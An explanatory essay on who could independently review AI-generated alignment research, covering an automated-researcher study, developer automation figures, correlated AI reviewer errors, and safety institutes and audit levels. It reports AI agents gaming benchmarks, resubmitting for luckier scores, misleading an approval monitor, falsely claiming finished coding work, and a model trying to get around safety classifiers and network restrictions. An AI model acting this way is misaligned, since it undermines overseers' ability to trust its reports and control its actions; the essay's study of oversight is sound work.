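# Outside Review of AI-Generated Safety Research: Roles for Independent Scientists, Safety Institutes and Regulators

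## What counts as AI-generated safety research, and how is it checked now?

Alignment research is the part of AI safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and tests whether they do. A researcher might build a test that catches a language model lying, devise a training method that makes it lie less, or write software that monitors a model's actions for signs of misconduct. Much of this work happens inside the developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They use the results to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

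AI agents now do some AI safety research. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can search the web, write and run code, read the output and choose the next step without a person typing each instruction. "AI-generated safety research" means safety research in which agents produced a substantial part of the ideas, code, experiments, analysis or writing. The boundary is blurry, but the term covers a study in which a scientist gives an agent a goal and reads its write-up two days later, and excludes one in which a scientist only has a chatbot tidy a plotting script.

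Developers want more AI-generated safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists potential help with solving alignment as one reason to automate research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, sketches how this could work. Each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The new generation then helps check the one after it. If nobody catches an error at one step, an unsafe model helps judge the next one, so it matters a good deal who checks the evidence.

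### One study, from idea to written claim

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents on the narrow task of finding a training method that reduces a known alignment failure in a small language model. The study covered ten such failures, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false), deception (saying something false under pressure despite having the correct information) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests wrapped in adversarial prompts). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and retrained open models with a few billion parameters.

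Four agents first read the literature and write a shared survey. Five more then work in parallel, each repeating the same loop for up to 48 hours. An agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of what the other agents have tried, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one. It then writes a mini-paper on the method that includes references, a training objective, the data and the settings, but no results. The system freezes this text before the method is scored, so the agent cannot change its account to fit the results.

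The agent then writes the code. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads it and rejects the method if it uses benchmark data or answers from a stronger model. Another monitor compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if the two differ materially. If the method passes both checks, the agent gets about half an hour on one graphics processor to train the small model. A separate evaluator scores the result, the score goes on the leaderboard, and a new session begins.

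The score comes from three to five public benchmarks (standard tests) per failure. On each one, the evaluator works out how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.4 on a benchmark and the retrained one scores 0.7, out of a maximum of 1, the method has closed half the gap. The agent tries to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The evaluator also disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

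To test whether the gains were real, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held when they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also ran Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial multi-turn conversations, and the retrained models did better than the baseline in almost every condition. The Petri result deserves more weight than the larger-model comparison on the hidden benchmark, because they had used that benchmark to choose which method to carry forward and had not used Petri to select anything.

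The comparison with people needs more care. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and together their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they didn't.

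But the agents, unlike the humans, could see their scores and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck pushes it upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which left no valid human score to beat. The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison, but as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods at scale, and people refine what the agents find.

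An AI monitor reviewed all 1,601 attempts afterwards for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated the benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approves proposals (some attempts involved more than one of these). None of the 39 became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only the cases the monitor caught, though, and according to the paper, the agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

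In the most consequential experiment, a smaller one near the end, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data and reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. The agent was trying to improve results on Petri, which was also used to measure its success, so the result lacks the independent test that the main experiments had. It also covers only the ten failures that the agent was working on.

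The paper lists further limits. Benchmarks and automated audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. Nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Stronger researchers with more time and better incentives might have set a higher human baseline. The approach also depends on already knowing how to measure the failures.

Those limits are clearer in the paper than in the version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. The blog post is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title omits "reliably" and confines the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The blog post describes the work as comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the paper, benchmarks or evaluations that people specified in advance decide this. The experiments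 are the same, and the paper's wording fits them better because fallible humans chose the benchmarks. Someone who read only the blog post would come away with a stronger claim than the data support.

### How much research do the developers' systems do?

Nobody outside the companies can say what share of safety research looks like this. The closest figures come from the developers themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at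 AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found no area at AL5. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages.

OpenAI uses a different measure. It announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company's research staff log 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, but that agents rarely do high-level planning. By November, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI claimed that agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour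 research tasks without human help but failing 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a trained model.

These numbers are self-reported, and they cover AI research of every kind. The term "AI R&D" often excludes safety. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines it as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Anthropic does include safety work in its total. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety took about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI drove. If both figures use the same definitions, safety work relied on AI about twice as heavily as the company's research in general. These figures cover one week at one developer, and they don't measure the quality of the work.

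METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress on capabilities, again without separating out safety research.

### What there is to check

A reviewer of AI-generated safety research could be checking a single study, a method in use, an overall safety assessment, or the process behind them. Each check requires different materials, and a clean result on one is weak evidence about the others.

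The smallest unit to check is a single study, where a reviewer asks whether the code does what the write-up describes, whether the numbers follow from the runs, and whether the conclusion follows from the numbers. Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Most alignment studies contain both. For example, whether a training script leaks benchmark data is a crisp question, while whether a lower deception score means a more honest model is a fuzzy one. Even tasks that seem crisp require judgement. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to build and how to read the transcript.

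Once a developer puts a method to use, checking it means testing the model it was applied to. A study can be correct about a two-billion-parameter model and still mislead people who apply its method to a production system, where the model is larger and later training may remove the effect. Fixing one failure can also make another worse, which is why Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together.

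Both feed into what Bowkis and colleagues call the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is safe, based on all the evidence. It can take the form of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), a risk report (a developer's written account of the danger its models pose) or someone's considered judgement. It can be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Suppose that three tests would each miss a scheming model 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand cases. If they share one blind spot and always miss the same cases, they fail together once in ten. An assessment that assumed independence when the tests shared a blind spot would be wrong, even though the 10% figure for each test was correct.

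Last, a reviewer could examine the process: who chose the questions, how many attempts each reported result took, what the monitors caught, and which findings were never released. A finished paper shows little of this unless its authors choose to disclose it. Chen and colleagues disclosed their 150 attempts per failure and their 39 cheating cases, and without those numbers their headline results would look stronger than they are. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a whole body of research among the tasks that people are bad at supervising, because it involves judging whether the coverage is broad enough.

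### The ordinary route today

Most checking happens inside the developer. Colleagues read the work, and increasingly AI systems read it first, as the code monitors did in the August study. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Anthropic also monitors how its agents behave. In August about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and Mint reports that one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. That system is meant to catch dangerous behaviour, so it is unlikely to flag an agent that honestly runs a badly designed experiment and draws the wrong conclusion.

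After that, the developer decides what to publish. The August study is relatively open, with public code, benchmarks and a long list of limitations. It also acknowledges feedback from Aleksandr Bowkis of the UK institute, a kind of informal outside comment. Outsiders have no comparable view of studies that a company keeps private. Even when an outsider has access, the developer can control what the public sees. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, saying that the details could help competitors.

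The more formal kind of outside review mostly concerns risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months under its voluntary safety policy. The commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review. METR has nonetheless reviewed one part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It wrote one review of the text as it stood on April 27 and another that takes account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR objected to the overall argument, which it thought missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. The report and the review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

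This route shows outsiders the overall assessment and whichever studies the developer chooses to release. They learn much less about the methods in use and almost nothing about the process. Anthropic has started to show outsiders more through embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access close to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

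## Why might a developer miss errors in safety research done by its own AI?

The fullest argument that a developer could miss such errors comes from a UK AI Security Institute paper by Bowkis and colleagues. They argue that even with honest agents, a developer could end up with a convincing assessment that a dangerous model is safe. They set aside two more familiar worries, that agents sabotage the research on purpose and that the research fails and everyone knows it. Some of the causes they describe would mislead any reviewer, inside or outside the company. Others come from working at the company, and outside review could plausibly fix those.

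### How honest agents could produce a wrong safety assessment

Before deploying a new model, a developer needs an overall safety assessment that puts the risk of scheming low and is calibrated. If the developer put the risk at 1% for each of a hundred models, about one should turn out to be scheming.

Reaching a calibrated estimate involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Not all fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise. Most people can tell whether a photo contains a bus, even though they can't write down a rule for it. Problems arise when people's judgements err in the same direction, because adding more judges then doesn't help. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. They abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley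 experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

One such task is measurement. Researchers can't safely give a possibly misaligned model the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model's network, or small models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much a proxy result reveals about the real model. Another such task is combining many results that share assumptions into one estimate.

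Physicists corrected their mistaken belief in the aether because they could test their ideas, fail and try again. Fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology, correct their errors less well. In alignment, a developer may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after deploying the model. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely with current models, which often state their bad intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Late discovery matters more with a model so capable that its first serious failure is hard to undo.

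If human raters consistently misjudge some kind of research, an agent trained on their ratings will learn the same misjudgements. Current models already produce convincing but false mathematical proofs and oversell unfinished work. On coding tasks that cannot be completed honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Prompting against cheating helps somewhat. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems with no special prompt and on 20% when the prompt discouraged it.

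These are stress tests, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary research. Bowkis and colleagues also concede that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today. They worry about harder work, where no failing test exposes the shortcut. Their concern grows if agents start to design metrics as well as optimise them, because a flawed metric affects every later study that uses it.

Sound studies can also add up to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten is unreliable.

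A hypothetical example shows how much an error in a shared theory can matter. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is scheming, and each paper's result is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it is not. Ten independent papers would lower the developer's estimate to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten papers is wrong, in which case they would get the same results whether or not the model was scheming. The estimate should then be about 9%, roughly ninety times higher, even though every paper reported its results correctly.

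These dependencies are hard to find. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot, but a group of papers can depend on each other in ways that don't show up when they are compared in pairs. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that treated this as out of scope becomes unreliable at once. The developer could ask an agent to select a few key papers so that there is less to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

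### Why errors by AI could be harder to spot than errors by people

People also make mistakes in safety research, so the argument requires a reason to expect AI mistakes to be worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five, most of which also apply when the reviewer is an outsider.

Developers train agents partly on human approval. This improves the work on tasks that people judge well, but on tasks they judge badly, it removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. An outside reviewer who only reads the write-up is also human and will probably miss many of the same errors. Rerunning the experiment gives the reviewer a better chance of finding them, because a persuasive write-up doesn't change what the code outputs.

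AI agents may make mistakes that a human researcher is unlikely to make, so a human reviewer may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test recognise the test. Models can also sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small clues, so a model might recognise a test from clues that no reviewer checks. Outsiders have no obvious advantage in catching these mistakes. If anything, the developer's staff are better placed because they see far more of what agents do.

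Agents that share weights and training data tend to think alike, so their studies tend to be more correlated than those of human researchers. Chen and colleagues sorted the training methods their agents proposed. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the small model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. A large body of work may therefore contain only a few ideas. Some of this convergence could come from the set-up, since the agents shared a literature survey and a leaderboard. On two other failures, they switched approach when a different one worked better. Human researchers follow fashions too. An outsider can point out the overlap or run a study that takes a different approach.

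Agents produce more research, so there are more errors, more connections between studies to track, and more pressure on reviewers to hurry. Chen and colleagues had agents write mini-papers partly because the agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Outside reviewers are likely to struggle more with this volume than the developer, since they usually have fewer people.

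**Arguments that people can't follow.** The case that a superhuman system is safe might rest on concepts that no human understands. Human reviewers outside the developer would have the same problem. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, and nothing in current alignment research is clearly an example of it.

### What is different about reviewing your own company's work

Commercial pressure is the most obvious of the reasons that apply to the developer in particular. An error in the safety evidence can delay a launch, and the staff who find it work for the company that loses money from the delay. Even an honest team with a deadline might recheck an alarming result but accept a reassuring one after a single check.

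Commercial pressure could plausibly lead a developer to miss errors, but there is little direct evidence that it does. The commentator thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 2* that Anthropic was right to release that model, but that its process for deciding was "breaking down" and not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. That is one observer's judgement, and it doesn't establish that money was the cause. A reviewer with no stake in the launch avoids this pressure, although some outside reviewers depend on developers in other ways.

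Colleagues also share assumptions, because they tend to use the same tools, read the same internal results and discuss what they mean. If everyone on a team treats a score on an automated audit as a measure of alignment, the team may never ask whether it is one. Bowkis and colleagues note that a developer's safety assessment can even be implicit in a survey of its research staff, and they cite the survey in the system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests) that Anthropic (2026) published for Claude Opus 4.6. The opinions in such a survey aren't independent, because the respondents have seen the same internal evidence.

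An outsider can question an assumption using only the published document, as the LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* does. Construct validity means that a test measures the thing it is named after. The post raises three concerns about Anthropic's assessment: that reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down, that Anthropic underestimates how often the model knows it is being tested, and that the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family. It claims that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

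Outside reviewers vary in how many of the developer's assumptions they share. Alignment is a young field with few experts, and many of them have read the same papers. A statistician or a specialist in psychological testing might be more likely to question something the whole field takes for granted, though they would need longer to understand the experiments.

### When the reviewer is the same model as the author

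The concern about evaluators from the same family applies even more directly to AI-generated research. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, approved it and later confirmed which attempts counted as cheating. If the model doesn't recognise some kind of mistake as a mistake, it could miss it at every stage.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

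When some models judged others, a judge that got a question wrong marked the same wrong answer as correct. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Having an outsider check the research with another company's model would probably help less than one would hope. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Outside reviewers will generally want to use the most accurate models available, which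 are also the ones most likely to share the errors of the model that did the research.

Other tests had similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters. GPT-4o is now an old model, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two quite different kinds of AI judge made many of the same mistakes, even when the experiments used each vendor's more advanced models.

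In the most relevant study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from AI reviewers built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A panel of AI reviewers from three companies therefore raises fewer distinct points than its size suggests.

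The same study still gives a reason to use AI reviewers. The one based on GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. No human reviewer raised about a quarter of the points the AI reviewers made. But the AI reviewers also shared weaknesses that human reviewers didn't have, such as a poor grasp of a subfield's conventions and a habit of exaggerating minor issues. An outsider would probably gain more independence by adding a human expert to the developer's AI reviewers than by adding another AI.

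AI reviewers may also have a bias that matters for safety research. In a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (2025), they inflated the scores of AI-written papers and persistently underrated human-written papers that contained critical statements, for example about risk. Safety papers contain many such statements. It's unclear whether newer models behave the same way, and none of these experiments measured how well AI reviewers find errors in alignment research.

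### Where an outsider could settle the question

Whether an outsider's different assumptions help uncover errors depends on the kind of claim under review. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people can evaluate them.

He calls the easiest kind "number go up", meaning research that succeeds if some clear metric improves. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like this, and so is some alignment work, such as reducing how often a model lies on a benchmark. An outsider can check the result by running the model on the benchmark or, better, on one the developer has never seen.

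The next kind is "normal science", which includes most experimental alignment research. The reviewer has to judge whether the experiment was good and whether the interpretation fits the data. Carlsmith's examples include the finding that language models fine-tuned on insecure code become misaligned in other ways too. People can disagree about what this means, but a sceptic can repeat the experiment and can usually test something else that the interpretation predicts. Mathematics belongs here as well, because people are fairly good at agreeing on whether a proof is correct. Carlsmith thinks humans have a strong record of evaluating this sort of work, and it is where outside review is most promising. If an outsider reruns the experiment and gets a different result, the developer can't dismiss it as a difference of opinion.

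Outside review is least promising for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which nobody can test by experiment or proof when it needs judging. Philosophy and futurism are his standard examples. In alignment, conceptual work includes identifying ways a future system might cause harm and proposing methods for controlling systems that don't exist yet. Reviewers can only think and argue about it, and experts in such fields often disagree for decades. An outside expert who rejects the developer's reasoning may be right but unable to prove it.

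The distinction complicates outside review because a safety case is partly conceptual. Carlsmith points out that someone has to combine different pieces of evidence into an overall judgement of risk. A deployment decision therefore rests partly on the kind of reasoning that reviewers are worst at settling.

I think outside review of safety cases can still be useful, even if it settles nothing. In the example of the ten papers, no new experiment is needed to raise the estimate from 0.1% to 9%. Someone only has to point out the shared theory and give it a 10% chance of being wrong. A person who doesn't already believe the theory is more likely to raise the issue, and the developer would then have to defend the theory or accept a higher estimate.

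As models have improved, researchers have begun to run experiments on questions about deceptive AI that used to be purely theoretical. Carlsmith hopes that automated experimental research will produce better ways to evaluate conceptual work, for instance by planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing which methods help people find them.

### The case for relying on internal review

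Developers can reasonably reply that they know their systems far better than anyone else. Carlsmith separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A detective might believe an alibi partly because it is coherent, and partly because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent such a detailed one. Developers have much more evidence about the process than outsiders do, because they can see how an agent was trained, how it behaves on tasks with known answers, and how many failed attempts came before the one it reported.

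Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that, during internal use, the model had occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, had tried to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outsider without access to the company's logs could not have found these cases. But the figure covers only what the monitoring caught.

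Developers also have reasons to want their safety research to be accurate. They would suffer if one of their models caused a disaster. As Carlsmith notes, agents that cheat or flatter hinder capabilities research too, so developers have a commercial reason to get better at catching them.

He thinks the commercial incentive to check this work offers only limited reassurance. A company can repeat a training run spoiled by a flawed result, but it may not be able to try again after a flawed safety case. The incentive could also take effect too late, if companies learn to check hard-to-measure work only once their systems are already dangerous. In addition, much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that weighs only its own losses will check less than the public would want.

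The developer can also build adversarial checks into its own work. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the danger that the model might alter the results of safety research, "either inadvertently" or in pursuit of dangerous goals. Anthropic is therefore already looking for the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and it used both internal and external reviewers for the report. Besides freezing the write-ups, Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block the agents' access to the hidden benchmark. Outsiders would find it hard to add safeguards like these after the research is done.

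I find this reply fairly convincing for a bug in the code or a leak of test data, because the developer has the logs and can check while the work is going on. It's weaker for an assumption that the whole company holds, or for a finding that would delay a launch. Even determined internal critics are often using the same models and reading the same evidence, and the managers who decide how to respond to their objections want to ship the model.

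## Which outsiders could do the checking, and what is each suited to?

Some outsiders are freer than others from the pressures and shared assumptions inside a company. University scientists, nonprofit evaluators, government safety institutes, commercial audit firms and regulators also differ in what they are allowed to see, whether they can demand access, and whether their findings become public.

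| Reviewer | What they mostly check | May they hold secrets? | Can they compel access? | Must they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University scientists | Published papers and publicly available models | Only under individual agreements | No | No, but their careers depend on it |
| Nonprofit evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce) | Models, risk reports, how developers use agents internally | Yes, under contract | No | No |
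| Government safety institutes (UK, US) | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards of models | Yes, including some classified material | No | No |
| Commercial audit firms | Whatever the client hires them to check | Yes, under contract | No | No |
| Regulators (such as the EU AI Office) | Whether developers meet their legal duties | Yes, under law | Yes | Depends on the law |

Everyone in the table except the regulators needs an invitation or has to work with what the developer has published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users.

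### Government safety institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is one of the largest and best funded of the government bodies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, but the institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff, so its total headcount is probably higher. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

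Its staff mostly test models. The Star reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. In April, theirs was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and they released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

This makes the institute well suited to checking safety methods in use. If a developer claimed that a new training method had made a model less deceptive, the institute could test the model without trusting the study behind the method. If the method had failed, the institute would find it harder to explain why, because developers don't tell its researchers how they train their top models. It also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

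The 2026 Budget also included £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Because the unit will respond after incidents, it can't replace reviewing the research beforehand.

The US counterpart is much smaller. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Slides from NIST (2026), the center's parent agency, list a budget of $11 million and a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million.

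The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Until this spring it published work that included evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited that work and asked the administration to let the center keep publishing where possible. Two former officials also told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

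Other parts of the government have become more secretive too. The letter describes an executive order that sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, under which the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share results with developers and researchers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that by September the White House had not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August.

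The center still issues guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the center developed with two security agencies for handling agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing. But if the center reviewed a developer's safety research today, the public might never learn what it found.

### Criticising the developer's case or building another one

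Nonprofit evaluators have come closest to reviewing safety arguments as a whole. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme, and Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave. METR has done two quite different jobs, reviewing several of Anthropic's risk reports and carrying out its own assessment across four companies.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an example of criticising a developer's case. Anthropic chose the evidence and argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, questioned staff, looked for weaknesses in the argument, and agreed with its conclusion. It said this was not a holistic assessment, in which it would have built its own case for or against the models' safety.

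METR (2026) did the same in March for the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with unredacted access. In May, METR (2026) published a less favourable review of Anthropic's section on automated research and development.

Critics can sometimes spot a scenario the developer left out, as METR did in May, but they can't easily supply the missing evidence. They also rely on the developer to answer honestly. METR said of its 2025 review that it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

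In an independent assessment, the reviewer decides which dangers to examine and gathers the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot of this approach that covers the risk of rogue deployments, meaning agents that run inside a company without its knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, METR tested internal models, with access to their written reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence. It asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but had no editorial control.

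An independent assessment does not inherit the developer's framing and lets the reviewer hold several companies to the same standard. It is also much more work. METR had a one-month window for four companies and still depended on their cooperation.

The difference between a critic and an independent assessor matters for AI-generated research. If ten papers all rest on one theory, a critic can only point that out, but an assessor could run another study that doesn't depend on the theory. That study might settle whether the risk is higher than the papers suggest.

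For now, developers can do without either kind of review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the authority to request outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that it had not done so.

### How much assurance an audit could give

Commercial audit firms have the least experience of the five. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside checking of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. They say no such audits existed when they wrote. They want private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, to do most of this work while governments set standards, accredit the auditors and penalise negligent ones, much as in company accounting.

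The paper's main argument against leaving audits to governments is that most struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. The British institute illustrates the hiring problem. According to The Star, staff below senior level can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR and the testing company UL Solutions, so its preference for private auditors deserves some scepticism. The proposal is still useful because it is specific about what an auditor could and could not conclude.

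It sets out four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are the paper's own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they could catch | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
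| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Unredacted safety cases, samples of training and test logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, data and relevant decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; weaknesses common to the whole industry |
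| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading inspection |

At these prices, the US center's $10 million a year would pay for ten AAL-2 audits at most.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most for AI-generated research. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so they would accept its account of what an agent did. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations and check whether it reported only the favourable ones. The check for selective reporting is important when each reported method is the best of about 150 attempts, as in the study by Chen and colleagues.

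Nonprofits have already done audits at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report among the first. The British institute could do the same, and so could a university team if a developer gave it access.

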